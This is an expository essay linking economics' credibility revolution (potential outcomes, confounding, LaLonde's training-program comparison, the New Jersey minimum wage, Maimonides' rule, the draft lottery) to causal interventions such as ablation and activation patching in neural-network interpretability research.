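# Economics' credibility revolution and causal experiments on neural networks

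## What a causal claim requires, in an economy and in a neural network

The credibility revolution is a change in how economists support claims about cause and effect. In the 1970s and early 1980s, much empirical work in economics fitted statistical models to data on wages, prices or crime and drew causal conclusions that relied on the models' assumptions, often with little argument that those assumptions were true. *The Credibility Revolution in Empirical Economics* (Angrist and Pischke, 2010) attributes the change that followed to research design. Economists began to look for close-to-random variation in the supposed cause, such as that created by a lottery or a quirk in an administrative rule, and to argue openly for treating it as random.

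Researchers who study neural networks also make causal claims. A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers, which an automatic procedure has adjusted to fit examples. In the field of mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to explain a trained network by its internal parts. They claim, for instance, that a certain component produces a certain behavior. They can test such a claim by changing the component, running the network again on the same input, and comparing the outputs. No economist can run this kind of experiment on an economy. Both fields rely on the same few ideas about what a causal claim means, most of which statisticians developed for studies of crops, patients and schoolchildren.

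### One unit, two outcomes

Take a ten-year-old pupil who could spend the coming school year in a class of 20 or a class of 35, and who will sit a test at the end of it. Write Y(small) for the score the pupil would get after a year in the small class and Y(large) for the score after a year in the large one. Statisticians call these the pupil's potential outcomes. The causal effect of the small class on this pupil is the difference between them:

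Y(small) − Y(large)

If a pupil would score 68 in a small class and 63 in a large one, the effect of the small class is 5 points. The statistician Donald Rubin put causal questions in this form in 1974, and Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, stressed that an effect is always relative to some alternative. The effect of a class of 20 may depend on whether the alternative is a class of 35 or a class of 25. Defining effects this way also assumes that a pupil's score does not depend on which classes other pupils attend. That is doubtful in a school and more so in an economy, where subsidized training for some workers may cause others to lose their jobs.

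The school can place the pupil in only one class that year, so only one of the two scores will ever exist. The missing score is the counterfactual. Holland named this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Nobody can observe both potential outcomes of the same unit, so nobody can observe the effect. The same is true of a country that raises its interest rates, because nobody can observe that country in the same year with rates unchanged. Imbens (2021), in *Causality in Econometrics*, describes causal inference as a missing-data problem. In a table with one row per pupil and one column per potential outcome, every row has a blank, and a larger sample only adds more rows with blanks.

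Holland saw two ways around this. A statistician can give up on the individual and ask for the average effect over a population of N pupils:

τ = (1/N) Σ [Yᵢ(small) − Yᵢ(large)]

The average effect equals the average of Y(small) over all pupils minus the average of Y(large) over all pupils. Different pupils can supply the two averages, so the effect can be estimated if the pupils in each kind of class are a fair sample of all pupils. The average may not match the effect on any individual pupil. For example, if half the pupils gain 10 points and half lose 10, the average effect is zero.

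A laboratory scientist more often keeps the single unit and assumes that it stays the same between trials. Holland's example is a light switch. Someone who flicks it and sees the light come on believes they know both outcomes for that room, with the switch on and off. This belief assumes temporal stability, meaning that the response does not depend on when the trial happens, and causal transience, meaning that one trial does not alter the response to the next. A lamp plausibly meets both conditions. A pupil who has already spent a year in the large class is a year older and has learned the material, so a second year in the small class would not show how the pupil would have done there in the first. An economy, like the pupil, changes with time and with earlier trials, while a trained neural network comes much closer to meeting both conditions.

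### Confounding, with numbers

Whether the pupils in small and large classes are a fair sample depends on how they were assigned. A hypothetical school district has 200 pupils, 100 of whom struggle with their work. In a large class, struggling pupils score 50 and the others score 80. A small class would raise every pupil's score by 5 points. The district gives most of its places in small classes to the struggling pupils.

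| | Pupils in small classes | Average score | Pupils in large classes | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Struggling | 80 | 55 | 20 | 50 |
| Others | 20 | 85 | 80 | 80 |
| All | 100 | 61 | 100 | 74 |

Small classes raise pupils' scores by 5 points but appear to lower them by 13. The 18-point error arises because the two groups would have scored differently anyway. If every pupil had been in a large class, those now in small classes would have averaged 56 and the rest 74. Prior difficulty with schoolwork is a confounder because it affects both which class a pupil attends and what the pupil scores. It therefore makes small classes and low scores occur together, although neither causes the other.

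The district is hypothetical, but Angrist and Pischke report that studies of schooling commonly found lower scores in smaller classes, even after adjusting for demographic differences. They attribute this at least partly to struggling children being placed in smaller classes. The true effect is less certain than the example suggests. Israeli pupils tested in 1991 appeared to gain substantially from smaller classes, but *Maimonides Rule Redux*, by Angrist, Lavy and colleagues, applied the same approach to pupils tested between 2002 and 2011 and found no effect.

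*Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) sets out three steps for any causal study, and they can be used to correct the comparison in the imaginary district. The researcher first defines the estimand, the exact quantity to be measured. Here it is the average difference in scores, over all 200 pupils, between a year in a small class and a year in a large one. Half of those scores don't exist, because each pupil spent the year in only one of the two class sizes.

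Identification means showing that the observed data determine the estimand under stated assumptions. Suppose that placement is as good as random among pupils with the same prior attainment, which Imbens calls unconfoundedness, and that each kind of class contains both struggling pupils and others. Then the researcher can compare struggling pupils between the two kinds of class (55 − 50), do the same for the others (85 − 80), and weight each difference by that group's share of the population to get ½ × 5 + ½ × 5 = 5.

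A causal claim also requires an estimator, a procedure that computes a number from a finite sample. Subtracting and weighting averages is one estimator, and a regression that includes prior attainment is another.

A bigger sample makes an estimate more precise but does not help with identification. If ambitious parents both push for small classes and help with homework, data on a million pupils will yield a very precise but wrong estimate of the effect of class size. The error may not be detectable from the data. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) works through this same structure, with one cause, one outcome and one measured confounder, and notes that its assumptions have no testable implications. The estimate's credibility therefore depends on the argument for those assumptions.

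That is why economists care so much about how units come to receive a treatment. In a randomized trial, the researcher assigns it by chance, for example by tossing a coin. The toss is unrelated to how well a child reads, so in the imaginary district the two groups would average about 70 and 65, and subtracting one average from the other would give the right answer. In a natural experiment, events or rules assign the treatment in a way that is close to random.

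### The parts of a language model

Most of the networks interpretability researchers study are transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. Software first cuts text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. The transformer takes the sequence of tokens and computes a probability for every token that could come next. After "The capital of France is", a competent model puts most of the probability on "Paris". A program then picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again for the next one.

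Between input and output lies a stack of layers. Each token enters the stack as a list of numbers, and each layer takes the lists from the layer below and computes new ones. These intermediate numbers are the activations. In the notation of Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, the activations at layer l are

a⁽ˡ⁾ = f⁽ˡ⁾(a⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾)

where a⁽⁰⁾ is the input and the activations of the last layer are the output. Inside a layer, attention heads move information from one position in the text to another. While the model processes the word "is" in the sentence about France, for example, a head can bring over information from the position of "France". Other components, small networks in their own right, then transform the numbers at each position separately. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model that researchers still use as a test case, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads in each.

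What every component computes depends on the model's weights, the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs. They begin at random values. Training goes through a huge collection of text in batches, and after each batch it shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the model's predictions on that batch better. Lesci and colleagues write the step as

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η∇L(θₜ₋₁, Bₜ)

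where θ stands for the weights, Bₜ for the batch, L for the prediction error, ∇L for the slope of that error with respect to each weight, and η for the size of the step. When training ends the weights stay fixed. Activations, by contrast, differ with every input.

A researcher who has a neural network's weights can record every activation in a run and overwrite any of them. An economist studying class size, by contrast, may have no measure of parental ambition. But the network's activations are unlabeled, so even with a complete record of several million numbers, the researcher still has to work out which ones matter for a given behavior and what they represent.

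### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Pearl sorts questions about causes into three levels and argues that evidence from a lower level cannot answer a question at a higher one. The lowest level is association. A shop's records may show that it sells more in weeks when its prices are high, perhaps because sales and prices both rise before Christmas. Joshi and colleagues give an example from language models, many of which refuse harmful requests. A pattern in the activations of a middle layer may predict whether the model will refuse without helping to cause the refusal. An earlier layer could cause both the pattern and, by a separate route, the refusal. The network would then contain a confounder, as the school district does.

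The effect of an intervention is the level above association. Pearl argues that past sales cannot establish what would happen if the shop doubled its prices, because customers may respond differently from the way they did when prices rose before, under other conditions. For the language model, researchers replace the activations at the chosen layer with other values, leave the rest of the computation alone, and compare how often the model refuses over a set of prompts. They may use ablation, which removes a component's contribution, or activation patching, which copies in an activation from a run on a different input. Either method shows the effect of that specific edit on the prompts tested.

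A counterfactual concerns a single case that has already happened. If someone took an aspirin and their headache went away, would it have gone away without the aspirin? Even a perfect trial on thousands of people doesn't settle this, because, as Pearl notes, nobody can rerun the treated patients without the drug. For a network, the corresponding question might be whether a certain change in the activations would have made the model refuse one user's prompt that had got it to comply with a harmful request.

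Joshi and colleagues regard counterfactual claims about language models as largely unverifiable at present. This seems too pessimistic for the simplest claims, which specify the prompt and the exact edit, because a researcher can test them by making the edit and running the prompt again. Their caution is much more justified when a claim involves a concept, such as the claim that the model would have refused if it had represented the request as dangerous. To test that, a researcher must first decide which numbers inside the model represent danger, and which others to hold fixed while changing them.

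### Running a model again and training it again

Rerunning works because a network meets Holland's conditions unusually well. A run leaves the weights unchanged, and the next run computes its activations afresh, so the earlier run doesn't affect it. Temporal stability needs more care when a program picks tokens at random, because two runs on the same prompt can differ even if the model hasn't changed. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) therefore distinguishes an intervention's effect on the model's outputs in general from a true counterfactual about one sentence, which requires the same random draws in both runs. Its method infers random draws that could have produced an observed sentence, then reuses them in the altered model.

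A model's outputs can vary even without random draws. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* notes that commercial services return different answers to the same question even when they always take the likeliest token. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a system that removes this variation, with an average slowdown of about 34 percent. With such precautions, a researcher can observe both potential outcomes for one unit. The unit is a single run of a model on a single prompt, and the treatment is a change to the model's activations.

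The fundamental problem of causal inference returns when the question is about training. Lesci and colleagues define a model's memorization of a text as the difference between how well it predicts the text after training on it and how well it would have predicted the text had training left it out. Nobody has trained the model without the text, so its performance is unobserved. Training again without the text is expensive, and it introduces other differences if the random starting weights or the order of the batches change. Lesci and colleagues object that averaging over many such retrained models describes a type of network rather than the particular model being studied. They instead use difference-in-differences, a design from econometrics that compares the change over time in a treated group with the change in an untreated one.

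*On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction* (2022) faces the same obstacle in studying the settings that researchers choose before training. Retraining nearly identical networks under every possible setting would take too much computation, so the study compares networks from a large existing collection, much as an economist compares countries.

Economists learned to find causes even though they could seldom intervene in an economy and could never rerun it. Interpretability researchers can intervene on a trained model and rerun it as often as they like. Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position* that these researchers nevertheless lack econometrics' habit of stating the assumptions under which a result supports a causal claim, since seeing an output change after an edit does not by itself establish why it changed. What should interpretability researchers learn from economists, and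 can they do better?

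## Why economists stopped trusting models fitted to observational data

From the 1940s to the 1980s, economists mostly worked with observational data, which are recorded without an experiment, and relied on theory to draw causal conclusions from them. Economists at the Cowles Commission, a research organization founded in 1932, developed this approach, drawing most on the work of the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo. In a 1944 monograph, *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*, Haavelmo urged economists to write their theories as equations with random terms so that they could apply modern statistics to them.

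Haavelmo wanted equations that would keep holding when parts of a system changed, as well as fit the data. *Emulating Experiments* (Panhans and Singleton, 2015) recounts his example of a car on a flat, dry road. A driver could measure precisely how the car's top speed depends on the position of the gas pedal, but that relationship might break down as soon as some part of the car changed. The laws of friction and heat would still hold. Haavelmo called relationships that survive such changes autonomous, and the Cowles economists set out to estimate the autonomous relationships in an economy. (Robert Lucas later based his critique of policy models on a similar worry.) Estimating these relationships was difficult because the prices and quantities in economic data usually result from several of them at once.

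### Supply, demand and a frost in Brazil

Suppose that buyers and sellers of coffee behave according to two equations, where P is the price, Q is the quantity sold, and u and v stand for everything else that moves demand and supply:

Demand: Q = 100 − 2P + u

Supply: Q = 40 + P + v

An economist wants to know the −2, the effect of price on the quantity people buy, but sees only one price and one quantity each year. Those are the values that satisfy both equations together:

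P = 20 + (u − v)/3

Q = 60 + (u + 2v)/3

The price depends on u, so whatever makes people want more coffee also raises its price. If u and v are unrelated and have the same variance, a line fitted to many years of prices and quantities will have a slope of about −0.5, which is neither the demand slope of −2 nor the supply slope of 1.

The Cowles solution was to find a variable that belongs in only one of the two equations. In this example, a frost in Brazil destroys part of the crop and lowers v by 30. If frost has no effect on demand, the average price rises from 20 to 30 in a frost year and the average quantity falls from 60 to 40. The change in quantity divided by the change in price, −20/10, is the demand slope. Frost is an instrumental variable here because it shifts the price and affects purchases only through the price. A variable that shifts only demand, such as the incomes of coffee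 drinkers, would identify the supply slope in the same way.

This calculation depends on the economist's untested assumption that frost doesn't affect demand. Sims (1980), in *Macroeconomics and Reality*, explained how that could be false. American coffee drinkers who read about the frost may stock up before the price rises. If they buy an extra 15 units at any given price, then the frost-year price is 35 and the quantity 45. The same calculation now gives a slope of −1, half the true figure, and the prices and quantities don't reveal the error. An economist might respond by assuming that a frost affects buyers only through the best available forecast of the price. Sims argued that this approach requires the economist to know in advance how far back past events influence present behavior.

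Large models of whole economies needed many such assertions. Sims's example, a model of the United States built by the Federal Reserve Board and MIT, treated more than 90 variables as exogenous, meaning that they affected the rest of the economy but were not affected by it. Many, such as exports and farm prices, were exogenous "by default", because explaining them would have taken the model's builders too far from their main interests. The builders also treated federal spending and the Federal Reserve's discount rate as exogenous, although governments and central banks respond to the economy. Sims called the resulting identification "incredible", meaning literally that it was not credible.

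Christiano (2012) describes Sims as holding that models identified in this way were not useful, but in the original article Sims accepted that they were useful for forecasting and policy analysis. Sims proposed an alternative, the vector autoregression, which predicts each variable from the past values of all the variables and drops most of the assertions those models relied on. Leamer (1985) agreed that it was useful for forecasting but observed that its advocates still drew causal conclusions from it, such as what effect a fixed rule for the money supply would have had.

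### Thirteen murders per execution

Edward Leamer had by then made a broader complaint. Leamer (1983), in *Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics*, imagined a farmer who notices that crops grow better under trees where birds roost and concludes that bird droppings raise yields. Another farmer uses the same data to credit the shade. Leamer divided the uncertainty of any such estimate into two parts:

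total variance = S + M

S is the sampling variance, which shrinks as the sample grows. M reflects possible bias from problems such as omitted variables and bad measurement, which a larger sample does not reduce. If a roomful of volunteers measures the width of a coin with rulers, adding three more roomfuls will halve the standard error, but by then the rulers are the main source of error and the researcher needs a micrometer.

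According to Leamer, researchers made matters worse by fitting many models, perhaps thousands, and publishing the ones they found pleasing. He called choices such as whether to fit a straight line or a curve, or whether to include the 1950s, "whimsical", yet the conclusion often depended on them. As a result, he wrote, "hardly anyone takes anyone else's data analyses seriously."

Leamer's example was the death penalty, then a contested political issue. The Supreme Court had in effect suspended executions in 1972 and allowed them again in 1976, in a decision that cited work by the economist Isaac Ehrlich. Ehrlich had used national data over time to estimate that executions deterred a substantial number of murders. He recognized that murder rates might also affect executions, so he used instrumental variables: past spending on police, total government spending, population, and the nonwhite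 share of the population. Angrist and Pischke point out that Ehrlich didn't explain why these were good instruments. Total government spending, for instance, is a good instrument only if it affects the murder rate through executions alone, but spending on schools or welfare could well affect the murder rate in other ways.

Ehrlich's critics mainly showed that his result changed with the mathematical form of the equation, the control variables, and especially the years in the sample. Without the 1960s, when executions fell sharply and murders rose, the deterrent effect seemed to vanish. Ehrlich replied that the decade should stay in because it supplied useful variation. Angrist and Pischke think both sides missed the main flaw, which was that Ehrlich had no source of variation in executions that was likely to reveal their effect on murder. The critics came close to this point when they suspected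 that something else had driven up murders in the 1960s, but dropping those years gave no reason to trust the estimate from the remaining ones.

Leamer analyzed different data, the murder rates of 44 states in 1950. An ordinary regression on all the available variables implied that each execution prevented 13 murders, with a standard error of 7. To see how much this estimate depended on the choice of variables, he imagined five researchers with different views about what causes murder, each of whom regarded some variables as essential and the rest as doubtful. He proposed a method called extreme bounds analysis, which finds the lowest and highest estimates a researcher could get by dropping the doubtful variables or combining them in any proportions.

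| Imagined researcher | Variables regarded as essential | Change in murders per execution |
|---|---|---|
| Right winger | Punishment | −22.56 to −0.86 |
| Rational maximizer | Punishment and economic conditions | −15.91 to −10.24 |
| Eye-for-an-eye | Probability of execution only | −28.66 to +1.91 |
| Bleeding heart | Economic conditions | −25.59 to +12.37 |
| Crime of passion | Economic and social conditions | −17.32 to +4.10 |

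The first two researchers would find that executions deter murder however they treated the doubtful variables, but the other three could conclude that executions cause murders. Leamer judged any inference from these data too fragile to believe. He added that the analysis ignored the possibility that high crime had led states to adopt the death penalty.

Other economists attacked the remedy. *What Will Take the Con Out of Econometrics?* showed that the extreme bounds could be calculated from a standard test statistic for dropping variables, and so gave no new information. It also argued that the method was as arbitrary as the selective reporting it was meant to replace, presumably because researchers must still decide which variables are doubtful. Ehrlich and Liu returned to the dispute in 1999 with *Sensitivity analyses of the deterrence hypothesis*, which applied extreme bounds to well-known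 models of demand, production and investment in skills, and argued that the results exposed flaws in the method.

### A check against a randomized trial

Nobody in the deterrence dispute could compare an estimate with the right answer. LaLonde (1986), in *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data*, found a case where this was possible. In the mid-1970s the National Supported Work program gave 9 to 18 months of paid work, in small crews with a counselor, to people who had great difficulty finding jobs: women on welfare, former drug addicts, former offenders and high school dropouts. At ten sites across the United States, administrators randomly assigned qualified applicants to the program or to a control group that got no help from it.

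Comparing the two groups afterward gave an estimated effect of $851 on women's annual earnings in 1979 and $886 on men's in 1978, both in 1982 dollars. The standard errors were $307 for women and $476 for men, so the men's estimate is fairly imprecise.

LaLonde then set the control group aside and worked as an economist without a trial would have had to. He took comparison groups from two national surveys, the Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID) and the Current Population Survey (CPS), and applied the usual statistical methods. Some groups included nearly all men under 55, while others included only men who looked more like the trainees. The table gives the men's results for four of the methods, in dollars.

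| Comparison group | Simple difference in 1978 earnings | Adjusted for age, schooling and race | Difference-in-differences, 1975–78 | Adjusted for all measured variables and 1975 earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial's control group | 886 | 798 | 847 | 662 |
| PSID, all household heads | −15,578 | −8,067 | 425 | −1,228 |
| PSID, not working in spring 1976 | −4,020 | −3,482 | 484 | −792 |
| PSID, not working in spring 1975 or 1976 | 697 | −509 | 242 | 397 |
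| CPS, all men | −8,870 | −4,416 | 1,714 | −805 |
| CPS, not working in March 1976 | −4,095 | −1,675 | 226 | −319 |
| CPS, not working in March 1976 and poor in 1975 | −1,300 | 224 | −1,637 | 1,466 |

With the trial's own control group, the choice of method hardly matters, because random assignment had already made the two groups similar. With the survey groups, the estimates range from a loss of $15,578 to a gain of $1,714. The largest estimated losses arise because household heads in the PSID earned about $19,000 in 1975, while the future trainees earned about $3,000. Adjusting for age, schooling and race removed only about half of that gap.

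Difference-in-differences did better, with four of its six estimates between $226 and $484. But LaLonde thought an economist without the trial's results would have had good reasons to reject them. The trainees were younger than the survey men, so their earnings would probably have grown faster even without the program. Their earnings had also fallen shortly before they entered it. People often apply for training after bad luck has temporarily lowered their earnings, so a method that compares earnings growth will count their recovery as an effect of the program, even though they would have recovered without it.

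LaLonde also tried a method developed by James Heckman that models the decision to take part as well as earnings, to correct for traits the surveys didn't record. It usually came closer to the trial's results, but still gave estimates from −$1,333 to $213 for men and from $439 to $1,747 for women, depending on the survey and on which variables he assumed had no direct effect on earnings.

### Why specification tests picked the wrong estimates

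A careful economist would have used specification tests, which check whether a model's assumptions are consistent with the data, to decide how much weight to give each estimate. The natural test here used earnings in 1975, before the program could have had any effect. If a method makes the trainees and the comparison group alike, it should find no difference between their 1975 earnings.

For women, this test could reject a good estimate. Using PSID women who had received welfare in 1975, and adjusting for age, schooling and race, LaLonde got an effect of $870, within $19 of the trial's result. But the same adjustment left a gap of about $1,500 in 1975 earnings, so an economist applying the test would have discarded the estimate.

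A bad estimate could also pass the test. When LaLonde kept only the women in that group who were not working when surveyed in 1976, the gap in 1975 earnings shrank to about $100, well within sampling error. The estimated effect varied little across methods, from $2,915 to $3,145, but it was more than $2,000 too high. LaLonde saw no way for a researcher without the trial's results to tell that this estimate was wrong.

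The earnings figures suggest that this happened because the two groups of women had very different prospects, even though they earned about the same at the start. Earnings in the trial's control group rose from $877 in 1975 to $3,819 in 1979 without any help from the program, while earnings in the survey group rose from $937 to only $1,602. One plausible reason is that the women in the trial had all applied for a job program, so they wanted work and were able to take it, which may not have been true of the women in the survey.

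### Whether matching rescues the estimates

Heckman and Hotz replied in 1989 that specification tests could still eliminate the worst methods. Imbens and Xu (2024), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, find that this reply had limited influence because many methods fit the data reasonably well but relied on different assumptions. Dehejia and Wahba gave a more optimistic answer in 1999. They recovered LaLonde's data on men from old computer tapes and kept those whose 1974 earnings were also known, which left 185 trainees and 260 controls. For these men the trial gave an effect of $1,794, about twice LaLonde's figure, perhaps because more of them had been out of work for a long time.

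Dehejia and Wahba used the propensity score, an estimate of how likely a person with given characteristics is to be in the program. They discarded survey men whose scores were below every trainee's and compared the trainees with the remaining men who had similar scores. Their results came close to the trial's, which they attributed to using only comparable people.

The success turned out to depend on the sample. When Imbens and Xu applied modern methods to LaLonde's original sample of men, most of the estimates were negative. Smith and Todd had reported similar results in 2001 and 2005. Even among Dehejia and Wahba's men, the estimates depended heavily on which survey supplied the comparison group. After Imbens and Xu removed people with no close counterpart in the other group, the estimates based on the CPS clustered around the trial's figure for the remaining men, $1,911. The estimates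 based on the PSID also agreed with one another, but they were all negative, while the trial's figure was $306. The standard errors are large enough that chance could explain this discrepancy.

Imbens and Xu then ran a placebo test, in which the researcher estimates the effect of a treatment on something it cannot have affected. They used 1975 earnings as the outcome, and every method estimated a large negative effect even though the program had not yet begun. This included estimates from the CPS data that had closely reproduced the trial's result. Matching deals with measured differences, and the test suggests that important differences remained. The close agreement that impressed Dehejia and Wahba's readers may therefore have been partly luck.

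Imbens and Xu allow that observational studies can work. They reanalyzed a survey of Massachusetts lottery players, which asked how the size of a prize affected people's later earnings. They used the players' earnings in the six years before they won as a demanding placebo test, and the data passed. The lottery had largely determined how much each player received, so less statistical adjustment was needed.

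### Sensitivity analysis or research design

Leamer's remedy would have exposed many of the bad estimates for men, which changed sign from one column to the next, but not the $3,000 estimate for women, which stayed about the same under every method LaLonde tried. An estimate that changes whenever the specification does is untrustworthy, but a stable one can be wrong too, because an unmeasured confounder can produce the same wrong answer in every specification. Angrist and Pischke make a similar point about the Coleman Report, a large 1966 study of American schools. It presented results from many specifications, but none separated the effect of school resources from the differences between the pupils who received them.

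Angrist and Pischke therefore give sensitivity analysis only a supporting role in the credibility revolution, behind research design. They note that Leamer treated the randomized fertilizer experiment as an ideal but did not advocate running trials or looking for natural experiments. This is a little unfair to Leamer, who welcomed the experiments then under way in economics and called for more effort to find "qualitatively different and convincing kinds of evidence." Such evidence helps because averaging two studies with unrelated biases of similar size cuts M in half, which respecifying a single study cannot do. But the method Leamer worked out in detail was for reanalyzing existing data.

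LaLonde's results supported randomized trials more directly. By the time he published them, an advisory panel to the US Department of Labor had considered the evidence, and there was a tentative decision to assign applicants at random at some sites of a new national training program. Panhans and Singleton found that terms such as "natural experiment" and "regression discontinuity" began to appear much more often in the leading applied economics journals around 1990, and that their use grew about fivefold between 2000 and 2010. But in 2010 Angrist and Pischke still found such designs rare in macroeconomics, the field Sims had criticized thirty years earlier.

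## Natural experiments and randomized trials in economics

Most studies associated with the credibility revolution use one of four research designs: difference-in-differences, regression discontinuity, instrumental variables or the randomized trial. Angrist and Pischke point out that the econometric methods behind the first three are not new, but economists now put more effort into defending them. Each design still needs assumptions. The main one concerns how people, schools or firms came to receive a treatment, and it is specific enough for other economists to debate and partly check.

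### Difference-in-differences: New Jersey's minimum wage

On April 1, 1992, New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour, the highest of any state. Textbook theory predicts that employers in a competitive market will cut jobs when labor costs more. Card and Krueger (1994) tested this in *Minimum Wages and Employment* by surveying 410 fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and in eastern Pennsylvania, where the minimum stayed at $4.25. They asked about staffing shortly before the increase and again about eight months after it. The table gives the average number of workers per restaurant, with each part-timer counted as half.

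| | New Jersey | Pennsylvania | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rise | 20.44 | 23.33 | −2.89 |
| After the rise | 21.03 | 21.17 | −0.14 |
| Change | 0.59 | −2.16 | 2.75 |

The estimate is the change in New Jersey minus the change in Pennsylvania:

δ = (NJ after − NJ before) − (PA after − PA before) = 0.59 − (−2.16) = 2.75

The first subtraction removes fixed differences between the states, such as the larger size of Pennsylvania's restaurants. The second removes changes that affected both states equally, such as a regional recession. Anything that changed in only one state remains in the estimate. The design therefore relies on parallel trends, the assumption that New Jersey's average would have changed by the same amount as Pennsylvania's if the minimum wage had not risen. Under this assumption, the counterfactual average for New Jersey is 20.44 − 2.16 = 18.28 workers. Most of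 the apparent gain of 2.75 comes from the fall in Pennsylvania, so someone who doubts that New Jersey would have seen a similar fall has little reason to believe the result.

New Jersey had passed its law in early 1990, when its economy was fairly healthy, so the rise was not a response to conditions in 1992. Unemployment increased more in New Jersey than in Pennsylvania that year, which should have made the estimate too low. New Jersey restaurants that already paid at least $5.00 an hour provided another check, because they hardly had to raise wages. They shrank by 2.16 workers on average, close to the average loss of 2.28 at Pennsylvania restaurants that reported staffing in both surveys.

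Another of the study's checks is much weaker than it looks. Using only Pennsylvania's restaurants, Card and Krueger tested whether job growth was related to how far each restaurant's starting wage fell short of $5.05. The law didn't apply there, so they should have found no relationship, and the estimate was close to zero, at −0.30. But its standard error was 22, while the corresponding estimate in the main analysis was only about 15. The check could have missed a spurious relationship as large as the study's main finding.

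The study also had only one survey from before the rise, so it could not show that employment in the two states had been moving together. Angrist and Pischke consider a long record of such parallel movement the most convincing evidence for the design. They give the example of homicide rates in Canada and the United States, which moved roughly in parallel for half a century, even as the United States stopped executions and then resumed them.

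The strongest challenge to the New Jersey result concerned the data. For *The Effect of New Jersey's Minimum Wage Increase on Fast-Food Employment*, Neumark and Wascher collected payroll records from 230 restaurants in the same chains. In these records, employment in New Jersey fell by 4.6 percent relative to Pennsylvania, whereas the telephone survey implied a rise of 17.6 percent for comparable restaurants. Changes in employment also varied three times as much in the survey as in the records. The interviewers had accidentally called eleven restaurants twice, and the differences between their answers suggest that about 30 percent of the variation in reported employment was error. But random errors make an estimate less precise and do not bias it, so they do not explain a gap this large unless they happened to favor New Jersey.

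Card and Krueger (1998), in *A Reanalysis of the Effect of the New Jersey Minimum Wage Increase*, used payroll data collected by the federal government. Employment grew about as fast in New Jersey as in Pennsylvania, or slightly faster. They traced the conflicting result to a few restaurants belonging to one franchisee, who had supplied the original Pennsylvania records. They also examined a 1996 federal increase that reversed the experiment, raising the minimum wage in Pennsylvania but not in New Jersey. Pennsylvania showed no relative loss of jobs. The government data make a large loss unlikely, but they also give little support to the 13 percent gain in the original survey, so an effect close to zero fits the evidence best.

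### Regression discontinuity: class sizes in Israel and Chile

Some rules treat people very differently on either side of a cutoff. Israeli public schools cap classes at 40 pupils, a limit that the rabbinic scholar Maimonides proposed in the twelfth century. If a school divides a grade of e pupils into as few equal classes as the cap allows, the average class size is

e / (⌊(e − 1)/40⌋ + 1)

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. A grade of 40 makes one class of 40, but a grade of 41 makes two classes averaging 20.5. The same thing happens at 80, where one more pupil reduces the average class from 40 to 27. Schools with 39 and 41 pupils in a grade are probably much alike in other ways, so a sudden difference in their test scores is likely to come from class size.

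Angrist and Lavy, in *Using Maimonides' Rule to Estimate the Effect of Class Size*, used these jumps to estimate the effect. Because schools do not follow the rule exactly, the jump in scores must be divided by the jump in actual class size:

effect per extra pupil = (average score just above the cutoff − average score just below) / (average class size just above − average class size just below)

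Suppose that actual classes average 36 pupils just below a cutoff and 26 just above it, and that scores are 2 points higher above it. Each extra pupil then changes scores by 2/(−10), or −0.2 points.

In Israel, smaller classes substantially raised scores in the fourth and fifth grades but not in the third. Angrist and Pischke group these estimates with several others that imply a gain of 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations when a class shrinks by ten pupils. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of that size would move the median pupil to between the 58th and 62nd percentiles.

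The key assumption, called continuity, is that everything affecting the outcome, apart from the treatment, changes smoothly through the cutoff. This fails if families or schools can choose which side they end up on. Researchers can check for this by comparing pupils' backgrounds on the two sides, or by looking for an unusual number of schools just past the cutoff. They can also restrict the comparison to schools nearer the cutoff, which reduces other differences between the two groups.

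These checks exposed a problem in Chile, where the cutoffs are multiples of 45. Miguel Urquiola and Eric Verhoogen found that class size dropped sharply at the cutoffs, as in Israel, but that pupils' households also differed sharply between the two sides. Most Chilean schools were private, and wealthier families could afford to choose schools just past a cutoff and had a reason to, since classes there were smaller. A simple comparison would have attributed some of the advantages of a richer home to small classes.

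There was a similar warning sign in Israel's later data, in which class size had no apparent effect. Angrist and colleagues found more schools than expected with just enough pupils for an extra class. They then used children's birthdays to estimate how many pupils each school would have had without manipulation, and again found no effect. In both the old and the new data, predicted class size was unrelated to family background after they controlled for a few other variables. Sorting therefore doesn't explain why the gains seen in 1991 had disappeared. Conditions in the schools may have changed, or chance may have contributed to the earlier result.

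### Instrumental variables: the Vietnam draft lottery

People who join the army differ from those who don't, so the difference between their later earnings is a poor measure of the effect of military service. The US draft lotteries during the Vietnam War made a better comparison possible. Each birthday was given a number, and men with low numbers could be drafted. Some men with low numbers failed the medical examination and some with high numbers volunteered, but the lottery still changed men's chances of serving for reasons unrelated to their abilities or ambitions.

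Write Z = 1 for a man whose number made him eligible for the draft, D = 1 for a man who served, and Y for his earnings. The instrumental variable estimate is a ratio:

β = (average Y if Z = 1 − average Y if Z = 0) / (average D if Z = 1 − average D if Z = 0)

Joshua Angrist's 1990 study gives the numbers for white men born in 1950. Those who were eligible earned $436 less in 1981 than those who were not, and were 15.9 percentage points more likely to have served. The estimated effect of service on annual earnings is therefore

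−436 / 0.159 ≈ −$2,740

The division is needed because eligibility did not affect whether most of these men served. If eligibility lowered earnings only by causing some men to serve, the whole $436 average loss must come from the 15.9 percent who served because of it. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error about half its size.

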